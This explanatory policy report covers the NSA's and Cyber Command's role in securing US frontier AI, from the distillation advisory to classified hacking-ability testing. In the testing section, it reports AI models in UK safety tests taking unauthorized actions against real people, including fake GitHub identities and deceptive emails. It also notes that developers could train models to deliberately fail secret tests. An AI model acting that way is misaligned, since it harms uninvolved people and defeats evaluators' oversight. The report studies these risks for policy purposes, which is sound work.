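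The company then searches its logs, cancels the stolen passwords and looks for anything the intruder left behind. If it finds a fourth address and reports it, the NSA can look for that address in its foreign collection and perhaps discover another victim. Both the company and the agency therefore get more from the exchange when the company reports back.

Each step takes time, and removing details that could reveal sources can take longest, because the people who collected the message have reason to object. A warning that arrives after ten days may be too late to prevent a theft, though it may help the company investigate one. The intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people when they learn of a planned killing, serious injury or kidnapping, but not a planned theft. Whether to tell a company about spies in its network is therefore largely a matter of policy and judgment. The NSA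 also can't warn of a plot it doesn't detect, and a spy who recruits an engineer over dinner may leave no communications to intercept.

NSPM-11 may make the first step of this process more likely to succeed. In section 4(e), the White House told the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI technology that threatens American security. Analysts who follow a foreign AI company closely are more likely to recognize when the company's engineers are talking about an American model.

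When many companies face the same danger, the NSA can publish a warning. In August 2026, for example, the NSA, the FBI and Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force published an advisory about QTFY, a hacking group linked to China (NSA, 2026). A public advisory reaches companies that have no relationship with the agency, but the hackers can read it too.

### The warning about distillation

On September 8, 2026, the NSA used this public route to help frontier AI companies. In a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying abilities from American models. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024, through millions of requests to versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

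Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations earlier in the year, and a White House memorandum in April had described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The September advisory added detail about which companies had used which models. For example, it says Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its models to reason, as Pogorelec (2026) also reported in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

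#### How the campaigns work

American AI companies restrict access from China, so those copying their models use intermediaries. The agencies describe a gray market of "transfer stations", services that pass a customer's questions to an American model and hide their origin. Others buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A central system spreads the questions over many accounts and cloud services, removes identifying details, and switches to another route when a company blocks one.

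The most valuable answers for copying a model show its reasoning, because a copy trained on the steps to a mathematics answer may learn a method that works on other problems, rather than a single fact. Companies often hide these steps from customers, but the agencies say DeepSeek used prompts that got models to write them out. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory also says that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. That speed suggests that MiniMax already had the accounts and software in place.

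#### How good the evidence is

Independent research supports part of this account. In May 2026 Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab documented transfer stations that openly sold access to Claude on the shopping site Taobao and elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. But Chinese programmers also use these services to get cheap access to a good model, so a purchase from one doesn't prove distillation.

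The agencies mostly give their conclusions about particular companies without the records behind them, so readers have to trust the agencies. American companies could have supplied some of the information from their logs. Details about how a Chinese company divides accounts among its employees are harder to see from outside and may come from intelligence, which would give the agencies a reason not to reveal their sources.

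Some of the details are also careless. The advisory says that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had launched V3 and R1 by January 2025 and updated both later. The agencies may mean the updated versions, but the printed dates still cannot all be right. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a license that lets anyone build on it.

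The agencies call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. Many news reports treated the figure as the whole cost of the model, but DeepSeek's technical report said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

The agencies' largest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, not just a supplement to it. The published figures on how much was copied can't confirm or refute this. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 10 billion tokens of copied answers would be less than 0.1% of that. But a small set of well-reasoned answers can matter a great deal late in training, when developers teach a model to work through problems. Just Security, a national security law website, observes that it is hard to measure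 from outside how much a distillation campaign improves the copier's model.

The claim about the Chinese government is the weakest. The agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that they give no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. Awareness alone would also show little, because the transfer stations advertise openly.

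Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run Global Times that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, said that developers everywhere use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry's denial is in some tension with its claim that developers everywhere use distillation. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, pointed out the same tension in the ministry's earlier defense of Moonshot, which denied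 the copying but also called the practice widespread.

The charge of a double standard is stronger. American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organizations who say the companies trained models on their work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* noted. The agencies answer that distillation itself is legitimate, and that they object to deceptive access that violates the American companies' terms of use. That distinction is sound, but violating terms of use is different from hacking, and an advisory can't decide which laws apply.

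#### What the agencies advise

The agencies recommend that companies look for unusual accounts, prompts and patterns of use. A new customer who reaches the usage limit on the first day deserves a closer look, as does a personal subscription with as much traffic as a large business. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading companies have mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse, partly because stricter checks make their products harder to use.

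They also recommend changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. The model might still answer correctly but show less of its reasoning, or reach the answer by a different route, to make the answer less useful as training data. The company would not tell the customer, because a copier who knew would change accounts. This may not work for long against the most capable copiers, who already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures, according to the same advisory.

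Any detector will wrongly flag some honest customers, who would then get worse answers without knowing it, even if they were relying on the model for medical or engineering work. The agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a company first has to recognize who they are. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advice is public, any heavy user may wonder about the quality of the answers they get.

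The third recommendation is for AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share what they find. A copier that spreads its questions evenly across ten services may look normal to each of them. But these companies compete, and the evidence they would share includes customer information. SecureWorld found no established mechanism for such sharing, and found that the advisory doesn't indicate who should organize it or what legal protection companies would need. In April, the White House had promised to share information on distillation attacks and help companies coordinate. Lawfare, another national security law site, called that plan underwhelming.

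The NSA could share intelligence that AI companies lack. Each company sees only the questions that reach its own models, while the agency may see, for example, the foreign servers that a transfer station uses or a Chinese developer's messages about which accounts still work. It could give every company the same list of server addresses without asking any of them to reveal customer data. According to Axios, Kratsios argued in April that models built on copied answers may not keep their abilities as detection improves. That depends on how quickly such lists arrive, since a copier can rent new servers in an afternoon.

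### A security playbook from Congress

A House bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919), focuses more on theft of model weights and research than on distillation, which affects what a model reveals to its users. It would require the NSA's AI security center to write an "AI Security Playbook" on defending the most capable AI from foreign states and other dangerous actors.

The playbook would identify weak points in data centers and at AI developers, along with the parts of a system, such as the weights or the main research insights, that would help a rival most. The NSA would have to consult leading developers and researchers. It would publish general guidance and put the details in a classified annex. It would also have to examine what level of security, if any, would require the government to take a substantial part in building or overseeing advanced AI. As part of this,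 it would have to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government facility, including how the project would vet staff and guard against insiders. The bill calls only for a study and would not give the NSA power to regulate companies.

A bipartisan group introduced H.R. 3919 in June 2025, and the House referred it to the Intelligence Committee. The bill has a Senate counterpart. Congress has already enacted much of the same idea in section 6601 of the defense policy act for fiscal 2026. The clearest difference is that section 6601 has no deadline, while the House bill would require a first report within 90 days and a final one within 270. Any version that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it or try to add the deadlines to another defense bill.

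### The NSA's December statement

On December 8, 2026, the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". In the same statement, the agency said the collaboration would let companies develop the technology "at full speed with confidence" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

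The December statement is about intelligence services, which can recruit or threaten employees as well as hack computers. This is a broader threat than the one in September's distillation advisory, which concerned Chinese businesses that questioned models through customer accounts. A company that improved its account checks after the September advisory would need quite different measures against intelligence services, such as limits on what any one engineer can copy and a confidential way for staff to report an approach from a stranger.

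The NSA's statement also appeared to respond to reports that AI companies had paused cryptography research under pressure from the agency, according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (Reuters, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). The NSA denied slowing down technology but did not say whether it had asked for a pause, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026).

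In the passages these outlets quoted, the NSA identified no foreign service, company or incident. It has good reasons not to discuss a current spying case, but fewer reasons to withhold the kinds of help it provides. The deadline for forming the section 4(c) partnerships had passed two months earlier, and the agency did not say how many companies had joined or whether any had agreed to red-team exercises or staff vetting.

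## Why does the NSA test commercial AI models for hacking ability, and should it?

The partnerships in NSPM-11 are meant to keep foreign spies away from American models. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed three days earlier, on June 2, 2026, the NSA also helps measure how well the same companies' models can hack, and its director decides which models hack well enough to warrant special handling.

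### Before the order

Testing had been civilian work. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, already had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on May 5, 2026, it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A few days later the announcement disappeared from CAISI's website. Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

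Claude Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, prompted the planned order. In April the company gave a preview to about 150 cyber defense organizations so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. An early draft of the order asked companies to give the government 90 days with such a model. Trump rejected it in May, hours before the planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The final version shortened this to 30 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

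### How the testing is supposed to work

The process begins with a test. The order gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop it and set a threshold. The test is classified, but a plausible version would have a model attack 100 practice networks and count how many it breaks into without help. Suppose the threshold is 60. A model that breaks into 45 networks in an hour might break into 70 if the testers give it a day and better tools, so the conditions of the test can matter as much as the threshold.

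The NSA director then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development, but the director does not need the developer's consent to make one. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, says a developer that declines to join the program still can't refuse the label.

A company that takes part gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days. The White House counted those days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", not from the public release. If the company then gives the partners access a month before the public, the public gets the model about 60 days after the government does. The company and the government choose the partners together, to help the operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves. A bank, for example, could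 use the model to look for security flaws in its own systems before criminals have a model as capable.

| Task | Who is responsible | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Test, threshold and voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The national cyber director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Finding that a model is covered | The NSA director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other Pentagon officials as appropriate |
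| Choice of trusted partners | The developer and the government | Nobody named |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | The national cyber director, the NSA and CISA |

NIST, the standards agency that contains CAISI, therefore has only a consulting role in work that CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said some officials regard this as duplication. Treasury's leading role is also surprising, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the confidence of companies and infrastructure operators, according to a source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), and Amazon went to him with its safety concerns about Anthropic's models.

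The order bars using any of this to require a license, preclearance or permit for new models. A company can release a covered model without showing it to anyone, and the order contains no penalty for doing so.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Finding flaws faster helps only if somebody can repair them. If four companies' models scan the same open-source library in one week, the volunteers who maintain it may receive hundreds of reports, many duplicated and some wrong. The order addresses this with a clearinghouse that companies can join voluntarily. It divides up the scanning, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which to repair first and helps distribute the patches.

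The NSA advises the Treasury on the clearinghouse but does not run it. The agency knows which flaws foreign hackers already use, which would help in deciding which ones are urgent. But it also exploits flaws to gather intelligence, which is a good reason to have another department in charge. Whoever runs the clearinghouse will have to guard its list of unrepaired flaws closely, since a thief could use it to plan attacks.

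The administration announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on July 14. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for records about the program, describes a weakness in the program's legal basis. Companies share information about flaws more readily because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits and disclosures, but those protections were due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed them. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. The House included an extension in its defense bill in July.

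### The framework nobody outside may read

The government intervened before the new process was in place. On June 12, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

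In early August a White House official said the voluntary framework was finished, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4 officials went through the final version with a handful of large companies, which agreed to it, but officials did not publish it. The order classifies only the test and the threshold, but the official told Axios that documents being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

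Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed, "state-of-the-art" and a risk to national security, but it doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a risk to national security. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. They asked for models as close to release as possible, which makes Sacks' point about delay less convincing, because a month-long review of a model that is ready to launch delays it by a month unless the company has other work to finish on it.

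The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Little can be controlled once a company has published a model's weights, but an open model could still be tested before release. As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework therefore also misses the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. American developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

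Protect Democracy asked a court on September 1 to speed up the release of the framework. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The government has also not published a list of the models it has tested or labeled. GPT-5.6 comes closest to a known case. OpenAI showed officials its capabilities before launch, but did so in June, before the framework existed. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". He did not say whether any developer had let the agency use an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Access to all models would go well beyond the order, which concerns only those with the greatest hacking ability. The request makes more sense given that the NSA wants to use these models in its own work as well as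 test them.

### The case for the NSA

The NSA employs people who break into well-defended foreign networks, and they are good judges of a model that does the same. A civilian laboratory can count how many exercises a model solves, but it has more trouble telling whether the model's methods are new or would work against a competent defender. The NSA can also build tests from material it could not give to anyone without a clearance, such as a copy of a military network or an unpatched flaw.

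Testing AI models for hacking ability is itself dangerous, which favors an agency with sealed facilities. In July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which does similar work to CAISI, ran hacking tests in which two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. A network with no outside connection would have prevented this, but a civilian agency can build one too.

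CAISI also has only about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year. Its British counterpart has about three times as many people. Some officials therefore want to send the testing through the NSA, which already works with CAISI. Gold also found people who disagreed, saying that CAISI was the only agency with the right staff for the work and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would get in the way.

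### The case for a civilian tester

The most common objection is that the test is secret, so a developer can't tell how close its next model is to the threshold. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane raised this objection in June and asked for criteria. The NSA has good reasons to hide the individual tasks. A company could train its model to pass them or to fail them deliberately, and some tasks may reveal how the NSA works. But those reasons don't apply to the general kinds of ability the test measures or to the rules for choosing partners.

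Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the related criticism that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. But they do take money from the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting government pressure.

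The NSA also stands to benefit from the abilities it is measuring. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A tester that hopes to use a model this way may be slow to recommend safeguards that would reduce its hacking ability, or may keep quiet about flaws the model finds during a test. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done either, but given the secrecy, such evidence would be unlikely to appear even if it had. The same conflict is more acute in the agency's work on codes.

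OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, sets out the fullest civilian alternative. Under its plan, Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and give it access to classified computers. The security agencies would have to lend it experts and data. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead. Developers would have to publish the findings and how they had responded.

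This is stricter than Trump's order because the evaluation is compulsory, but more lenient because the rules would be public and the decision would stay with the company. It also suits OpenAI, which has worked with CAISI for years and wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Even so, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Trump's order "gets the balance right". Representative Lori Trahan gave a different reason for civilian oversight, that it "can be seen and questioned". She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge.

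CAISI's present state weakens this argument. Its responsibilities are not set out in law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes, so the White House can change them at will. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the report, adds that officials at the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A civilian tester in that position is hardly more open than the NSA. Moving the work there would do little good unless Congress first protected the center's independence.

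The NSA's skills and buildings are strong reasons for it to take part in the testing, but much weaker reasons for its director to make the final decision. OpenAI's plan would keep most of the benefit by having the agency supply experts and difficult tests to a body that is publicly accountable for the results.

### Does it amount to licensing?

Critics on the left and the right argue that the voluntary program is a licensing system in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument from the left. The government took Anthropic's models off the market in June, and two weeks later OpenAI, presumably aware of this, agreed to restrict its own. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, treats the same events as proof that the order created an involuntary approval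 system. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the approvals "almost vibes-based".

Defenders can point to the order's text. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop one. Gold reported that some people in Washington also defend the administration's flexible approach because fixed rules could soon be out of date. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that no public rules or court review limit such actions.

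The critics have the stronger argument about pressure, but they are wrong to blame the NSA's test. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models with export controls, which do not depend on any finding by the NSA director. Abolishing the test would leave that power in place. The prospect of a court challenge also offers limited reassurance. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and the company Legion LegalTech sued only a week before they ended. When a company restricts its own model after a request, as OpenAI did, there may be no order to challenge.

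Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, thinks secret testing makes this worse. In a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Ball argued that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is the way to keep the system from becoming a licensing regime. A company can use public results to show that its model passed and that officials are holding it back for some other reason, which it may not be able to do if the results are classified.

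### Testing a model's power and protecting the model

The NSA's test measures how well a model can hack other people's computers, not how well the model itself is protected. A model can score very high even if its owner keeps the weights on a poorly guarded server. The order lists protection from theft among its aims, but a finding that a model is covered does not require the company to improve its security.

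The finding is still useful to the people who guard models. A foreign service that steals a model with exceptional hacking ability can use it at once, without the owner's safety filters. The NSA and a willing company could therefore begin their red-team exercises and staff vetting with the covered models. They should then extend this work to other models, because a model that is mediocre at hacking may be excellent at weapons research or at designing the next model, and the test measures neither. The list of covered models would also interest spies, which is a fair reason to keep parts of it secret until the models are public.

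Testing can also give thieves another place to steal a model's weights. Testers who used the company's own service would reveal their classified questions to the company, which is a reason to copy the weights to a government network. That copy adds risk even if the government protects it better than the company does. If a thief had a 2 percent chance of getting the weights from the company during the month of review and a 0.5 percent chance of getting them from the government, the copy would raise the total risk from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent.

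The order tries to reduce the risk of theft by making access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insiders. The framework reportedly requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model, and it would also limit employees' access during the review. Nolan takes this to include the company's own staff, in which case the review might make the original weights safer for a month. Afterward, staff would regain their normal access, and anyone who had stolen an engineer's password could use it to reach the weights again. To remove the extra risk from the government's copy, the testers would have to delete it when the review ends, which is awkward for an agency that also wants to use the model.

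## What can Cyber Command do against those who attack AI systems?

Cyber Command can break into an attacker's computers and disable them if the president, or an official acting under authority he has delegated, approves. The NSA's warnings and tests don't affect those computers. Cyber Command's known operations have usually stopped opponents for days or weeks. Whether an interruption of that length would protect an AI company depends mostly on whether the attacker already has a copy of the model.

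### Three missions

The Department of War Cyber Defense Command, a part of Cyber Command, runs and defends the Pentagon's own networks. It began as a headquarters, and in December 2024 Congress ordered the Pentagon to make it a subordinate command with lasting responsibility for those networks, according to the notes in U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*. When a network's own staff need help, Cyber Protection Teams join them. The Defense Command is the only part of Cyber Command that guards AI systems every day, because military models run on the networks it defends, and it guards them as it would any other software. A protection team may well catch an intruder who has altered a model's file, but it has no special way to notice that a painted sign has fooled the model.

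The command's second mission is to support other military commands. Rudd told the Senate that his staff had combined hacking and intelligence with Southern Command's operation in Venezuela. In a war, such support might include attacks on an enemy's AI. This support does little to protect American AI, and it draws on the same limited supply of trained people.

The Cyber National Mission Force defends the country against foreign hackers. It would probably carry out any military response to a foreign state's attack on an AI company. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counts work with allies as a separate fourth mission, though the National Mission Force does much of it.

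Congress changed the command's statutory purpose in January 2021. That purpose had been to prepare forces for assigned missions, and it is now to "direct, synchronize, and coordinate" military operations in cyberspace to "defend and advance national interests". Protecting American AI fits easily within that wording, though the command still needs orders to act.

Cyber Command also needs enough available people. It carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 and expected to exceed that in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The total is a poor measure of effort, since a check of one base's network and a months-long campaign against a foreign spy service could each count as one mission. In September, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said the Pentagon received far more requests for cyber operations than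 its forces could fulfill, according to Otto's *Pentagon cyber chief* (2026). A request to help an AI company would have to compete with requests from generals planning for a war in the Pacific.

### Hunting abroad and trading data

Since 2018 the Pentagon has followed a policy, called "defend forward", of disrupting foreign hackers at the source, even in peacetime, instead of waiting for them on American networks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Nominee to Lead NSA and CYBERCOM* describes how Cyber Command used the policy against Russian troll farms, which spread propaganda through fake social media accounts, to protect the 2018, 2020 and 2022 American elections.

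"Hunt forward" missions are a less aggressive form of the same policy. A foreign government invites an American team to search its networks for intruders. The team brings its own equipment, works beside the host's defenders, and takes home samples of any malicious software it finds, which the command often publishes. The Cyber National Mission Force has deployed on such missions more than a hundred times, to over 30 countries, and carried out more than two dozen in 2025, according to Rudd.

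AI companies can benefit from this without taking part. Hackers reuse tools because good ones take months to write. If a team finds a new backdoor on a ministry's mail server in eastern Europe and publishes a description, an AI company in California can search its own machines for it the same day, and the hackers must then write another. A hunt-forward team could also, in principle, search the networks around an American company's data center in an allied country if the company and the host government both agreed, though there is no public record of this happening. Inside the United States, the command would need a request through civilian authorities.

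The command also trades information with more than a hundred companies through a voluntary program called UNDERADVISEMENT. A company might report that someone at a certain internet address has used stolen passwords. The command's analysts may recognize the address from another case, tell the company what else to look for, and pass the lead to operators who can act against the server behind it. That last step distinguishes the program from an ordinary warning service. Rudd credited the program with "significant operational successes" but gave no examples and named no members, so outsiders cannot tell whether any frontier AI company belongs.

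A company that wanted closer help could sign a cooperative research agreement with Cyber Command, which may offer one because it legally counts as a federal laboratory. These agreements let the command's specialists work with a network's defenders on better ways to detect break-ins.

### What past operations achieved

Cyber Command keeps most of its operations secret. Two of the best-documented ones protected elections, and both were brief.

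On November 6, 2018, the day of the congressional elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg. Its employees posed as Americans on social media and had interfered in the 2016 presidential election. The Washington Post reported the operation the following February, and President Trump confirmed it in 2020. Officials wanted only to keep the company from spreading false claims during the vote and the day or so of counting that followed. American operators had also sent messages to some of the company's staff to show that the United States knew who they were. The company got back online, and Russian operations linked to it targeted Americans again before the 2020 election. Outsiders cannot tell how much the company would have done on election day without the operation.

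TrickBot was a network of more than a million infected computers. Its Russian-speaking operators let other criminals use it to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. American officials feared an attack on voter rolls or vote-reporting systems before the 2020 election. On September 22 and October 1, the infected computers received a false settings file that directed them to take commands from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. Each computer that accepted the file stopped receiving the criminals' commands. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported the sabotage, and a week later the Washington Post identified Cyber Command as the source. The Post's sources did not expect the operation to destroy the network permanently.

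The criminals began rebuilding almost at once. In the same month, Microsoft got a court order against TrickBot's servers in the United States and worked with internet companies abroad to disable the rest. By October 18 it had disabled 94 percent of the control servers it had found, including most of the replacements. TrickBot still recovered, and its operators did not retire it until early 2022. A private company with a court order had therefore achieved at least as much as the military, although the two campaigns ran so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

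Both operations had the advantage of a deadline. Taking a troll farm offline for two days is useful if those are the two days that matter, but a thief who wants an AI model can usually wait until the disruption ends.

### Stopping a theft, and coming too late

An operation could still help while a theft is under way. Suppose intruders are copying a one-terabyte file of weights to a rented server abroad over 30 days, slowly enough to avoid notice. If Cyber Command disables the server on the tenth day, the thieves will have about a third of the file. That third is nearly worthless, because a model's later calculations depend on its earlier ones and will not work with most of the weights missing.

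But if the stolen password still works, the thieves can rent another server the next morning and continue where they stopped. The operation protects the model only if the company cuts off their access at about the same time. A company that knows how the thieves got in could probably stop them without Cyber Command. Cyber Command helps most when the company does not yet know how they got in, when one foreign server supports attacks on several companies, or when the NSA learns of preparations for a break-in before it starts.

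Once the thieves have the complete file, Cyber Command cannot take it back. They can keep a copy on a pocket-sized drive in a safe, so operators who delete every copy they find on foreign servers still cannot confirm that none is left.

Cyber Command faced a milder form of this problem in 2016, in Operation Glowing Symphony, when it took over accounts that the Islamic State group used to run its propaganda sites, locked out the owners and deleted files. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the group had restored much of the material or moved it elsewhere. NPR later reported more favorably that months of continued pressure had badly weakened the group's media operation. Propaganda has to stay online to be useful, so the group kept exposing it to attack, whereas a thief can run a stolen model on computers that aren't connected to the internet.

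The command could also try to disrupt the data center running the stolen model, since serving a frontier model to many users takes a large number of advanced chips. Delay matters more here than with most stolen technology because frontier AI companies release new models every few months. A stolen model loses much of its value within a year, while drawings for a jet engine stay useful for decades. But none of the operations described above shows that the command could delay a determined state for a year, and sabotaging a major data center is a far more serious act than shutting down a rented server.

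Other attacks on AI give Cyber Command even fewer targets. Chinese developers accused of distillation send their questions through many resellers and switch routes when one closes. The command could disable a reseller's servers, but an American company can close the reseller's accounts more cheaply and without risking an international incident. Someone who poisons training data may only need to post text on public websites, and an employee who photographs design notes for a foreign intelligence service may not use a server at all.

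#### Could the threat of retaliation deter thieves?

Sutton told the House in April 2026 that "a purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient". Her argument has some merit for AI companies, because a foreign service that fails to steal a model can easily try again, while the company has to stop every attempt. If the United States regularly wrecks the service's servers and exposes its tools, each attempt takes more work and the service can make fewer of them.

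Deterrence, though, requires attackers to expect to lose more than they gain. A stolen frontier model could save a state billions of dollars and years of work, so losing a few dozen servers and having to rewrite some software would be a small loss by comparison. Sutton's own testimony gives another reason for doubt, since she noted that the Chinese hacking groups Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon had persisted even after they were discovered. Secrecy also weakens the threat, because a service that doesn't know why its servers failed has no reason to change its behavior. That may be why the command sent those messages to the Russian trolls.

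The better argument for these operations is that they slow attackers down. Hackers who have to replace servers and find the flaw that let the Americans in have less time to steal models. This helps even if the operations deter nobody, but only for as long as the command keeps up the pressure, and its teams are already short of time.

### What can hold up an operation

The government has to know whom it is attacking, with a degree of certainty that depends on the operation. Officials need to know what a server is doing before they disable it for receiving stolen files, and who sent the thieves before they retaliate against a government. Capable hackers route their work through rented machines and hijacked home routers in several countries, and may copy another group's tools. Investigators can often identify the group eventually from its habits, its mistakes or an intercepted message, but a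 confident attribution may take months, while the theft itself may take only days.

The server may also be in a country that has nothing to do with the attack. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that, before Glowing Symphony, US officials argued over whether to warn the countries that hosted the Islamic State's files. The State Department, the FBI and the CIA favored telling them, since a surprise could damage cooperation that the United States relied on. Pentagon leaders thought it unnecessary. AI thieves would have good reason to choose servers in countries friendly to the United States that have fast connections, because their traffic looks ordinary there. If the server is in the United States, the case belongs to the FBI and the courts. Police in allied countries can also seize a server and preserve evidence that a remote attack might destroy.

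Escalation is a further risk. According to Rudd and Sutton, China's hackers have been gaining access to American power, transport and communications systems so that they can disrupt them in a crisis. A government whose data center fails might use that access to retaliate, and American AI companies depend on the same electricity as everyone else. Governments have mostly responded to spying by exposing or obstructing it. If the United States starts responding with destructive attacks, other governments may do the same to the NSA's targets and tools, because the United States also spies on foreign technology programs.

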